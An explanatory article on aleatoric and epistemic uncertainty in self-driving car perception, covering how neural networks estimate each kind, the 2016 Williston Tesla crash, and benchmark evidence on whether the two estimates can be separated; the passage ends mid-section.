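# Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Self-Driving Car Perception

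## What are the two kinds of uncertainty, and why should a self-driving car tell them apart?

A self-driving car's perception software can have two kinds of uncertainty about what is in front of the car, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the observation, such as when glare washes out the image or an object is so far away that it covers only a few blurred pixels. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the software has learned, such as a kind of vehicle that never appeared in its training data. The names come from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge.

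The software is usually a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that engineers fit to labelled examples. It takes in camera images, radar returns or laser scans and gives each possible class a probability. In semantic segmentation, it does this for every pixel or laser point, so that each can be labelled as road, car or person, for example. The network can give a high probability to the wrong class, so these probabilities can be misleading as a measure of confidence. When the probability is low, engineers cannot tell why from the number alone.

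Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, define aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, which collecting more data would not remove. It can be constant or vary from one input to the next, and the varying kind matters more for vision. For example, when a model estimates depth from a picture, its prediction should be confident for a richly textured scene with strong vanishing lines and very uncertain for a featureless wall. McAllister, Gal, Kendall and colleagues (2017), in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, give an over-exposed image as another example.

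Kendall and Gal treat epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about a network's weights. Many settings of the weights usually fit the training data about equally well, and a distribution over weights gives each setting a probability given the data. The probable settings make similar predictions where training examples were plentiful, but their predictions can differ where there were none, because training did not constrain them there. Adding examples of those missing cases reduces the disagreement, which is what Kendall and Gal mean when they write that data can "explain away" this uncertainty. Nobody can compute the exact distribution for a large network, so every practical method approximates it.

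McAllister and colleagues also call epistemic uncertainty a measure of "familiarity", meaning how close a new situation is to those in the training data. An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD), such as a kangaroo for a network that learned only from European streets. In Kendall and Gal's pictures, aleatoric uncertainty was high for distant objects, reflective surfaces and object edges, while epistemic uncertainty rose on people in a dataset where people were rare. In the slides for their conference talk, McAllister and colleagues distinguish the two by how to reduce them, with better sensing for aleatoric uncertainty and more data for epistemic. Later researchers have questioned defining the two this way.

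### A rare vehicle in fog

Real scenes involve both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a mobile crane stands in fog and the training data included no mobile cranes. The network must classify a patch of the image as vehicle or background. Suppose also that the network's plausible weight settings fall into two equally probable groups. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Scene | Probability of "vehicle", one half of the settings | Probability of "vehicle", other half | Average | Entropy of the average |
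|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car, thick fog | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Crane, clear air | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Crane, fog | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last column is entropy, which measures how spread out the class probabilities are. It is calculated as H = −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. For two classes, the maximum is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

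Every row ends in the same average and the same entropy, so a planner that receives only the average cannot distinguish uncertainty due to fog from uncertainty due to a lack of training data. The earlier columns show the difference. For the ordinary car, every weight setting gives the same uncertain prediction. For the crane in clear air, each setting gives a confident prediction, but the predictions conflict. The crane in fog has some of both. Clear air would remove only the uncertainty due to fog, while adding a few thousand labelled cranes to the training data would remove only the conflict.

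Even this is too simple, because fog may itself be rare in the training data, in which case it raises both kinds of uncertainty. Thick fog can also hide the features that make a crane look unfamiliar. The settings then all predict fifty-fifty, so the epistemic part looks small even though the network has never learned about cranes.

### The safety argument of 2017

McAllister and colleagues describe how engineers build self-driving software as a pipeline. The perception component finds the objects around the car and works out the car's own position. The prediction component uses that scene to forecast how other road users will move, and the decision component turns the forecast into steering and braking. An early error affects the later components, and McAllister and colleagues point out that errors can add up to a disaster even when each component, tested alone, stays within its tolerance.

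Most segmentation algorithms of the time made hard classifications, outputting only the most probable label. The next component therefore couldn't distinguish a label with a probability of 51% from one with 99.9%. The paper therefore argues that every component should accept and output probability distributions. The decision stage can then weigh the consequences of plausible mistakes in earlier components and choose the action with the best expected result.

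In their example, an oncoming car at an intersection is about to turn across the self-driving car's path. Perception detects the car but misses that it is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. If perception outputs hard labels, the prediction system has no evidence of a turn. If it outputs probabilities, perception may make the same mistake, but it still assigns some probability to the indicator being on, and the prediction system can calculate the chance that the other car will block the way.

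In a made-up example, perception gives a 0.3 probability that the indicator is on, and cars turn 90% of the time with it on and 5% of the time with it off. If perception passes on only the label "off", the predicted chance of a turn is 5%. If it passes on the probability instead, the prediction is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 31%, which is enough reason to brake. McAllister and colleagues give no figures, and the caption to their diagram describes the situation as hypothetical.

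The pipeline can recover from a perception error only if perception gives a sizeable probability to what it missed. If the network had given the indicator a probability of 0.001, the pipeline would have passed on a confident error, just as it would with a hard label. The paper acknowledges this limitation, warning that existing approximations can underestimate the model's variance.

The example also does not require distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty. If there is a 31% chance of a turn, the planner should brake whether the doubt came from glare or from an unfamiliar indicator design. It needs a trustworthy figure for total uncertainty, which is the uncertainty of the final averaged prediction from both causes together. Separating the causes is useful only if it affects what the car or its makers do next.

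### Why the cause of doubt matters

McAllister and colleagues write that a car should act more cautiously when uncertainty is greater, whatever its source. They recommend sensor fusion, which combines cameras, radar, laser and infrared so that one sensor makes up for the limits of another. They also mention moving to get a better view, and an alarm that sounds when the car cannot determine what to do and the passenger has to take over. They note that enough data reduces epistemic uncertainty. They do not assign one response to noise and another to ignorance, though that step is a fairly natural inference from the definitions.

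If the uncertainty comes from noise, such as glare, slowing down gives the car time to get a closer and clearer view. Another sensor may already have detected the object, since radar does not depend on visible light. More training images of the same glare would help little. If the uncertainty comes from gaps in the network's training, slowing down still helps, but a clearer image may not help the network recognise the object. The car then needs a fallback that does not depend on recognition, such as keeping well clear of the object, stopping or handing over control. Afterwards, engineers need the recording for their next training set. Kendall and Gal support part of this reasoning when they argue that safety-critical systems need epistemic uncertainty to detect situations unlike the training data, because aleatoric uncertainty alone does not identify them.

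If a self-driving car mistakes a gap in its training for noise in the image, it creeps forward, waiting for a picture that will never become clear. With the opposite mistake, it stops for every patch of glare, and its makers pay people to label images that don't improve the network.

### The crash at Williston

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a semitrailer turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Both 2017 papers mention the crash in their introductions and say the perception system confused the white side of the trailer with bright sky. Both cite an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

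NHTSA's report on that investigation, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), describes an emergency braking system designed for rear-end collisions and does not mention the sky. The camera's chip classified vehicles using a large dataset of their rear ends, in which the side of a trailer would not have been a "true" target. The designers built the radar to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the brakes came on only if both sensors agreed. NHTSA concluded that braking for crossing traffic was outside the system's expected capabilities, and none of the companies it contacted had designed their systems to do so either.

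The bright-sky explanation came from Tesla. DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) attributes it to the company's website, and IEEE Spectrum's *Fatal Tesla Self-Driving Car Crash Reminds Us That Robots Aren't Perfect* quotes the same statement.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, finished its inquiry in September 2017, after both papers had appeared. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) agrees with the regulator that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness told investigators that glare was not a problem. Tesla's explanation could still be right, since a sunlit white panel can blend into a pale sky without any glare. The images that investigators recovered from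 the car's camera could not settle the matter because they did not show the crash. The board gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, together with the car driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had allowed that inattention.

The two explanations for the camera's failure involve different kinds of uncertainty. White against a bright sky is an ambiguous observation, so the uncertainty in the first explanation is aleatoric. In the second, it is epistemic, because the system had learned from a dataset that showed vehicles from behind but not from the side. Nobody has established which kind was present in the crash that motivated the research.

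Kendall and Gal end their paper by claiming that real-time Bayesian deep learning, which uses neural networks with a distribution over their weights, could have averted the disaster. Nobody has tested this, and there are reasons to doubt it. The network would have had to be uncertain about the trailer, and the braking system, which its makers designed to avoid false alarms, would have had to act on that uncertainty. The estimate would also have had to arrive in time. Their network took 150 milliseconds per image, and its epistemic estimate needed 50 passes, which often made it 50 times slower. At that speed, an estimate would take about 7.5 seconds, during which a car at the Tesla's 74 mph covers about 250 metres. According to NHTSA's reconstruction, the trailer was visible to the driver for at least seven seconds.

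An alarm for the driver might not have worked much better. According to the NTSB, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

Crossing traffic remains difficult for driver-assistance systems. In March 2019 another Tesla hit a crossing semitrailer in Florida, the subject of NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. In a test by the American motoring club AAA, which Automotive Fleet reported in November 2026, three of four 2026-model cars failed to avoid a crash when another vehicle turned into their path. The test resembles the 2017 intersection example. Neither the Florida crash nor the AAA test is evidence for or against uncertainty estimates.

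### What the 2017 paper left open

McAllister and colleagues considered it an open problem how to represent epistemic uncertainty efficiently. Perception could pass its uncertainty on as a set of samples, each an alternative version of the scene, but they thought this was of limited use in real time. Prediction, the next stage, was also an open problem, since they knew of no work on it that took uncertain input. They suggested one possibility, a map of the probability that each spot on the road is occupied, in which each object would count in proportion to the probability that it exists, spread out over the places where it might be. They expected this map to be extremely hard to compute fast enough.

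They also asked for better ways to measure whether the uncertainty is right, beginning with calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is correct. If a network labels 1,000 pixels as road with 90% confidence and 800 of them are road, it is overconfident by ten percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE), now a common summary, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. A low ECE on familiar streets does not guarantee a low one on unfamiliar streets.

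For out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, researchers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC measures only the ranking, a network can have a high AUROC even if all its confidences are too high, and engineers still have to choose the uncertainty score at which the car should brake.

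You can't tell from either number whether an estimate has identified the right cause of uncertainty. The slides by McAllister and colleagues list accurately distinguishing different modes of uncertainty as a separate unsolved problem.

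## How do neural networks estimate each kind?

Driving datasets can include the true distance to each point in a photograph, measured by a laser scanner, but they contain no labels for uncertainty, so networks have to estimate it indirectly. They usually estimate aleatoric uncertainty from the size of their own errors during training. They usually estimate epistemic uncertainty from either the disagreement between several versions of the network or the distance between a new input and the training data.

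### Learning the noise from the errors

The depth network that Kendall and Gal built has two outputs for each pixel. One is the predicted distance and the other is a variance, σ², which is the squared error to expect. Training adjusts the weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For one pixel, the loss is

loss = error² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

where the error is the gap between the predicted and true distances. The formula follows from assuming that errors have a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with variance σ².

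Suppose the prediction is off by 2 metres. The loss is 2.00 if σ² = 1, 1.19 if σ² = 4 and 1.51 if σ² = 16. The first term is large when the variance is too small, and the second is large when it is too big. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the square of the error, which is 4 here.

The network has to output σ² without access to the true distance, so it can't match each pixel's error exactly. It can only learn how large its errors tend to be on each kind of image. If its errors on featureless walls are 1 metre half the time and 3 metres the other half, the best single variance for such walls is the average squared error, which is 5. If its errors on nearby textured surfaces are around 0.1 metres, the best variance there is about 0.01. When a new blank wall appears, the network outputs a high variance because the wall resembles those on which it made large errors in training. Training requires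 no labels other than the true distances, since the errors are computed from them.

The loss also changes how the network learns depth. It divides the squared error by the predicted variance, so pixels with a high variance count for less and wrong labels have less effect. Kendall and Gal call this learned attenuation. They had the network output the logarithm of the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and used the absolute error because it usually works better than the squared error for this kind of task.

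For classification, the network outputs a raw score and a noise level for each class. The software draws many noisy copies of the scores, converts each copy into probabilities with a function called softmax, and averages the probabilities. The loss is low when the average gives the correct class a high probability.

Suppose a pixel's score for "car" is 2 higher than its score for "background", which gives "car" a probability of 0.88. As a simplification, suppose the noise moves that gap up or down by 3 with equal chance. The average probability of "car" then falls to 0.63. If the label is "car", the noise raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.46, but if the label is "background", it lowers the loss from 2.13 to 1.00. The noise therefore lowers the average loss if more than about 23% of such pixels are labeled "background". The network could also lower the loss in that case by reducing the gap between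 the scores. Many later methods leave out the noise and use the entropy of the ordinary class probabilities as the aleatoric estimate.

Either version needs only one pass through the network. Both assume that the new input resembles the training data, because the network learned how large its errors are from that data. A network trained without any examples of cranes, for instance, has not learned how large its errors on cranes are. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) goes further, saying that aleatoric uncertainty is only meaningful for inputs that resemble the training data.

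### Comparing several versions of the network

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random set of the network's units for each example, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, introduced, leaves it on:

1. Run the image through the network with, say, a random 20% of the units switched off, and record the prediction.
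2. Run the same image again with a new random selection, and repeat.
3. Average the predictions to get the final answer, and use their spread as the epistemic uncertainty.

Switching off different units has the same effect as using different weights. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout amounts to fitting an approximate distribution over the weights, so each pass uses one sample from that distribution. The method assumes that this distribution is close enough to the true one. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) questions whether that holds when engineers don't tune the dropout rate to the data. Any sensible approximation has to depend on the training data, but a fixed rate of 20% stays the same whether the network trains on a thousand images or a million, even though the weights change.

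Researchers choose how many passes to run. Kendall and Gal used 50, while Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, used ten. In principle, the passes can run in parallel, taking no longer than a single pass, but Kendall and Gal found this difficult for a network with dropout throughout because the graphics processor ran short of memory. If only the last few layers use dropout, the earlier layers need to run just once.

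A deep ensemble replaces the random switching with separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues start each network from different random weights and train it on the whole dataset in a different order. They recommend five networks by default. At test time, every network processes the image, and the software averages their probabilities. They also tried giving each network its own random sample of the data, a common way to make ensembles more varied, but this worsened the results. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks usually do better with more data.

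Networks that start from different random weights end up with different final weights, so their predictions can differ where the training data did not constrain them. An ensemble of five networks needs five training runs, five passes per input and enough memory to hold all five. The method relies on the training runs covering the plausible explanations of the data reasonably well. But networks with the same design and training images can make the same mistake, and their disagreement is then close to zero.

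A version that needs less computation, the deep sub-ensemble, duplicates only the last part of the network. Landgraf and colleagues run one shared encoder, which turns the image into internal features, and then ten decoders, which each turn those features into labels. Because all ten decoders receive the same features, their disagreement doesn't reflect uncertainty about the encoder.

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, by McAllister and colleagues, warns that uncertainties from ensembles "cannot necessarily be combined together in a meaningful way", though a pipeline of components has to combine them. It adds that ensembles may not capture the right type of uncertainty for safety applications. The paper favors Bayesian methods, in which the rules of probability determine how one component's uncertainty feeds into the next. An ensemble's weights have no such basis. Giving each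 of five networks a weight of 20% is a convention, so an obstacle that only one of them detects is not necessarily there 20% of the time.

Bayesian averaging also has weaknesses. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that it assumes the true model is among the candidates, and that even an exact calculation might be unreliable in conditions unlike the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues treat the members of an ensemble as samples from the distribution of weights that random initialization and training produce. This lets them apply the Bayesian formulas, but the distribution is still not the one Bayes's rule would give. MC dropout has a milder version of the same problem, because its distribution is only an approximation.

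### Splitting the total

Once there are several predictions, two formulas divide the total uncertainty between the causes. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) sets out both. The first is for quantities such as depth, where each network, or each dropout pass, outputs a prediction and a variance:

total variance = variance of the predictions + average of the predicted variances

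Suppose three networks estimate an object's distance as 20, 22 and 24 metres, and each predicts a variance σ² of 1. The epistemic part is the variance of the three estimates around their mean of 22, which is (4 + 0 + 4) / 3, or 2.67. The aleatoric part is the average predicted variance, which is 1. The total is 3.67, or a standard deviation of about 1.9 metres. The estimate is rough with so few networks. Dividing by two instead of three, as statisticians often do for small samples, would raise the epistemic part to 4.

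The second formula is for class probabilities and uses entropy:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + mutual information

The average entropy is the aleatoric part. Mutual information, the epistemic part, is whatever remains. Here are three pairs of networks that each estimate the probability that a patch of an image is a pedestrian:

| Two predictions of "pedestrian" | Total entropy | Aleatoric: average entropy | Epistemic: mutual information |
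|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

These are the probabilities from the earlier example of the car and the crane. Both cases average 0.5, but the formula distinguishes them.

Mutual information also measures how much someone would expect to learn about which network is right by finding out the true label. If two networks give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the label nearly rules one out, but if both give 0.5, it doesn't help decide between them. Engineers can therefore use mutual information to choose which images to label next.

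*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) describes the entropy formula as the most widely used split, but lists mathematical objections to mutual information and instead uses a variance formula for each class. For the predictions 0.99 and 0.01, the variance formula splits a total variance of 0.25 into 0.24 epistemic and 0.01 aleatoric, which is similar to the entropy formula's split. Experiments are needed to show whether either formula separates the causes in a real network.

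Driving studies often don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Landgraf and colleagues report the entropy of the averaged prediction for both MC dropout and the sub-ensemble. Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues (2025) do the same in *OCCUQ* for the dropout and ensemble methods they compare with their own. This entropy measures total uncertainty, so if it detects unfamiliar inputs poorly, mutual information from the same networks might do better.

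In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs*, Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner (2025) defend using total entropy for dropout and ensembles. They argue that neither the aleatoric nor the epistemic part has a defined value for an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, because the training distribution doesn't determine the right class probabilities for it. Mukhoti and colleagues apply that argument only to the aleatoric part and use mutual information on OOD inputs. Software can calculate both parts for any input, so the disagreement is about how to interpret them.

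### Outputting the amount of evidence

Evidential deep learning gets an epistemic estimate from one network and one pass. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replace the softmax function with one that outputs an amount of evidence for each class, which can be zero but not negative. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. If S is the sum of the parameters and C is the number of classes, then

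probability of class c = α_c / S, and u = C / S

where u is the uncertainty score. With no evidence at all, every α is 1, S equals C and u is 1. As the total evidence grows, u approaches zero.

With two classes, "pedestrian" and "background", parameters of (50, 50) give S = 100 and u = 0.02, while parameters of (1, 1) give S = 2 and u = 1. Both predict a probability of 0.5 for each class. With (50, 50), the distribution is concentrated near 0.5, so the network has plenty of evidence that the patch is ambiguous. With (1, 1), every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Sensoy and colleagues give an example with ten classes and 40 units of evidence for one of them, so S is 50, u is 0.2, and the favoured class has a probability of 41/50, or 0.82.

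The training loss adds the squared error of the probabilities to the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, so producing evidence lowers the loss when it helps to fit the labels. A penalty, phased in over the first ten rounds of training, reduces evidence for wrong classes. For an image the network can't classify, the penalty pulls all the Dirichlet parameters back towards one.

All of this happens on training images. The method assumes that an unfamiliar object will also produce little evidence, but nothing in the loss requires it. If a crane is similar enough to a lorry, the network may output a lot of evidence for "lorry".

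The score u also doesn't depend on how the evidence is divided between the classes. *Invascal* (Turacan, Reichert and colleagues, 2026) compares the parameters (50, 50, 1) with (100, 1, 1). The first prediction is evenly split between two classes and the second is confident in one, yet u is about 0.03 for both. The paper therefore also calculates the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which distinguishes the two cases.

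Their own design for laser scans uses one branch of the network to output class probabilities and another to output a single strength, which represents the amount of evidence. With three classes, if the first branch gives one class a probability of 0.90, its final probability is 0.48 with a strength of 1 and 0.85 with a strength of 30. They train the strength to match the probability that the first branch gave the correct class, up to a cap. This is a sensible way to predict mistakes, but it makes u harder to interpret as epistemic, because an ordinary car in fog also gets a low probability for the correct class, so the network learns to output a low strength and a high u for it.

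### Measuring the distance from the training data

Density-based methods use a network's features, the list of numbers produced by the layer just before the final classification. Mukhoti and colleagues train the network as usual, then run the training set through it once more and record the features. For each class, they calculate the mean of the features and how they vary together, which defines a Gaussian distribution. They combine these distributions into a Gaussian mixture. The density of a new input's features under this mixture is the epistemic score, and a low density means high uncertainty. The entropy of the ordinary class probabilities gives the aleatoric estimate, which they trust only if the density is high.

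Suppose a network had a single feature, with cars clustered around 10 and pedestrians around 20, each with a standard deviation of 1. An unfamiliar object with a value of 30 is ten standard deviations from the center of the nearest cluster, so the feature density there is practically zero. A standard classifier that divides the classes at 15 would classify it as a pedestrian with near certainty, because 30 is further from the dividing line than a typical pedestrian's value.

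The network only has to process each input once. The software computes the score by comparing the input's features with the mixture, which already summarizes the training data, instead of measuring the spread of answers across repeated passes.

Heidrich and colleagues adapted this method to 3D occupancy prediction, in which a network uses images from six cameras to predict what fills the space around the car. The network divides this space into 640,000 cubes, each half a metre wide, and assigns each cube to one of 17 classes, including "unoccupied". The researchers fitted one Gaussian per class to the cubes' 32 features, using up to 200 million sets of features for each class. This gives every cube an epistemic score in one pass through the network.

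The method depends on unfamiliar inputs having unfamiliar features. A network that learns only to tell its training classes apart may discard whatever distinguishes a crane from a lorry, and the crane then lands inside the lorry cloud. Researchers call this feature collapse. To discourage it, Mukhoti and colleagues want distances between features to stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

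K₁ × input distance ≤ feature distance ≤ K₂ × input distance

The lower limit keeps the features of different inputs apart, and the upper limit stops trivial changes to an input from moving its features too far. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which helps preserve differences, and spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch distances. Heidrich and colleagues applied spectral normalisation only to the new final part of their network. For the rest, they assumed that the lower limit held because the network has residual connections, which do not guarantee it.

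Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner combine a Gaussian mixture with sampling for LiDAR, the laser scanner on many self-driving cars. Their network turns each scan into an image with 32 features per pixel, and each class has two Gaussians. They give each Gaussian's means and variances probability distributions instead of fixed values. For every scan, they draw 20 versions of the mixture, and each version assigns each pixel to the class with the highest density. The entropy of a pixel's 20 choices is its epistemic score. The score is zero if all 20 choices are the same and 0.69 if they split evenly between two classes. The network runs only once per scan because they sample only the mixture.

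This score detects unfamiliar objects only if the sampled mixtures disagree about their class, because it doesn't measure distance from the training data directly. In the one-feature example, the object at 30 is far from everything in the training data, but nearly every sampled mixture would still assign it to "pedestrian". Its score would be close to zero, while the density score that Heidrich and colleagues use would flag it.

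## Do the two estimates measure different things?

Kendall and Gal tested their split by changing the data. If the estimates work as defined, more training images should lower the epistemic estimate and leave the aleatoric one alone, while unfamiliar images should raise only the epistemic one. For depth they used Make3D, a set of photographs with laser-measured distances, and for segmentation they used CamVid, a set of street scenes. The unfamiliar images showed indoor scenes. These are Kendall and Gal's averages over all test pixels:

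| Task and share of training set | Test images | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, quarter | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Depth, half | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| Depth, all | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Depth, quarter | Indoor | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| Depth, all | Indoor | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Segmentation, quarter | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Segmentation, half | CamVid | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| Segmentation, all | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
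| Segmentation, quarter | Indoor | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| Segmentation, all | Indoor | 0.264 | 11.8 |

The two tasks use different units, so only rows for the same task are comparable. The depth results on Make3D are as expected from the definitions. With four times as many training images, epistemic variance fell by 64%, while aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5.

The segmentation results fit less well. Kendall and Gal write that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data, but it rose from 0.111 to 0.264 when the model trained on all of CamVid was tested on indoor images. Epistemic variance still rose much more, almost ninefold. Training on more street scenes also did not lower the epistemic estimate indoors, which went from 10.9 to 11.8.

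Kendall and Gal also trained some networks to estimate only aleatoric uncertainty and others to estimate only epistemic uncertainty, then measured how accuracy changed as they discarded the most uncertain pixels. The results were very similar for both kinds of network. Kendall and Gal suggest that when a network models only one kind of uncertainty, its estimate partly makes up for the missing one. A carmaker that installs only one estimate therefore can't assume that it reflects only one kind of uncertainty, though this doesn't show that the two estimates coincide in a network that models both.

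### A test on street scenes

Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *VALUES*, built a test in which they controlled both causes. They trained networks on images from the video game GTA5 and used photographs of real streets, from the Cityscapes dataset, as the unfamiliar images. To create ambiguity, they took five classes, including cars and people, and randomly changed a third of the labels to an invented twin class, such as "car 2". They then asked four questions:

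| Question | Answer if the split works | Answer on street scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Do aleatoric measures find the ambiguity? | Yes | Partially |
| Do epistemic measures find the ambiguity? | No | No |
| Do epistemic measures detect unfamiliar images? | Yes | Yes |
| Do aleatoric measures detect unfamiliar images? | No | Mostly not |

For the questions about ambiguity, each uncertainty map was correlated with a map of where the labels varied. On game images, the correlation for an ensemble of five networks was 0.27 for average entropy, the aleatoric measure, and −0.23 for mutual information, the epistemic one. The signs are right, but a correlation of 0.27 is weak. Most methods placed aleatoric uncertainty along the edges of objects, although the label changes affected whole objects. A network designed to output several plausible segmentations did better, with a correlation of 0.70.

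For unfamiliar images, the ensemble's mutual information had an AUROC of 0.90 when the researchers summed it over the image and 0.91 when they used only the most uncertain patch. Its average entropy scored 0.67 and 0.29. With MC dropout, mutual information scored only 0.51 and 0.40, which is chance or worse. The formula and the images were the same, so whether the split works depends heavily on how engineers produce the predictions. An alternative that needs less computation was to run one network on mirrored and noisy copies of each image, and the mutual information between those runs scored 0.93 to 0.94.

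An experiment with simulated spheres shows when separating the two estimates is useful. When the training images contained no ambiguity, the ensemble's two measures detected unfamiliar shapes about equally well, with scores of 0.95 and 0.94. When the researchers blurred some of the familiar spheres, the score for average entropy fell to 0.44, while the score for mutual information fell only to 0.85. Similarly, a self-driving car that ranks scenes by aleatoric uncertainty could put an ordinary car in fog above a crane in clear air.

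The AUROC of 0.90 on street scenes doesn't show that an ensemble would detect one strange object on a familiar road, because switching from a game to photographs changes the texture of the whole image. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, by Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), also objects to the label changes, because a simple hand-coded addition to the network could reproduce them perfectly. The addition would only have to split the probability of "car" into two thirds "car" and one third "car 2", without using the image. By contrast, glare and distance affect only some images, so a network has to learn to recognise them.

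Kahl and colleagues make three criticisms of Kendall and Gal's validation, and two are correct. The test images had labels from only one annotator, so there was no independent record of which pixels were ambiguous. The comparison across datasets also reports only average scores, which a few images with extremely high scores can raise. AUROC avoids this problem. The third criticism is that Kendall and Gal measured epistemic uncertainty with the entropy of the averaged prediction, which captures total uncertainty. Their methods section does describe that entropy, but the epistemic column in their segmentation results is the variance of the network's raw scores.

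Kahl and colleagues also tested whether separating the two uncertainties helps in practice. On street scenes, aleatoric measures were best at finding images that the network had segmented badly. Epistemic measures were generally better than total uncertainty for choosing which images to label next, which is one of the main uses of epistemic uncertainty, but they were only marginally better than choosing at random.

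### Estimates that rise and fall together

Mutual information and average entropy can each measure what it is meant to and still rank most images similarly. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied the entropy formula to twelve methods, including deep ensembles, MC dropout and evidential learning. The rank correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means that both put the images in exactly the same order.

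Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and the networks have learned less about them. To estimate how much, the researchers compared the networks' epistemic estimates with how much human annotators disagreed about each image, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. They used a different decomposition formula here, so this figure is only roughly comparable with 0.78.

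Arithmetic also makes the two rankings agree. The two parts add up to the total and neither can be negative, so both must be close to zero when the prediction is nearly certain. Easy images therefore rank low on both estimates, even if the estimates differ on the hard ones. But arithmetic does not easily explain another result. Mucsányi and colleagues took the ensemble variant that was best at detecting unfamiliar images and replaced its best-performing score with the one the formula prescribes, and its advantage over an ordinary network disappeared.

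The researchers had more success with two separate tools: a Mahalanobis score, which measures distance from the training data much as density-based methods do, and the entropy of a plain classifier. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score was also the best detector of unfamiliar images and was unrelated to human disagreement, as an epistemic score should be. However, the researchers had tuned it on the same level of image corruption that they used in the test, and it no longer led at the next level. The density method of Mukhoti and colleagues, which was not tuned this way, came last, with an AUROC of 0.675.

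The test's "unfamiliar" images were ordinary ImageNet photographs with added distortions such as noise and blur. These distortions make an image unlike the training data, but they also destroy information, so a perfect aleatoric estimate should rise too. The benchmark is still strong evidence that the standard formula doesn't give two independent numbers, but it is weaker evidence about which method would recognise a new kind of vehicle.

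Christensen and colleagues compared 19 combinations of aleatoric and epistemic methods and found that ensembles best separated the two types of uncertainty. Their score compares how well the theoretically appropriate measure and the other measure perform the same task. For example, if mutual information had an AUROC of 0.90 for detecting unfamiliar images and average entropy had 0.60, the score would be 0.25, while equal results would give zero. An ensemble of ordinary classifiers did best overall, possibly because separate training runs produce more varied networks than dropout does within one run.

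They used only medical images (lung scans, throat scans and photographs of the retina), cropped around the region of interest. Four or five specialists labelled each image, which captures real ambiguity better than randomly changing labels does. But none of the images resembles a street with dozens of objects at different distances. The researchers acknowledge that the score doesn't directly measure whether the two estimates depend on each other. Even in the ensembles, the average epistemic estimate was less than a fifth of the aleatoric one, and disagreement among ensemble members tends to shrink further in larger models.

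### When more data does not help

Researchers usually define epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more training data would remove, and they measure it with mutual information. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that this definition and this measure can lead to opposite conclusions.

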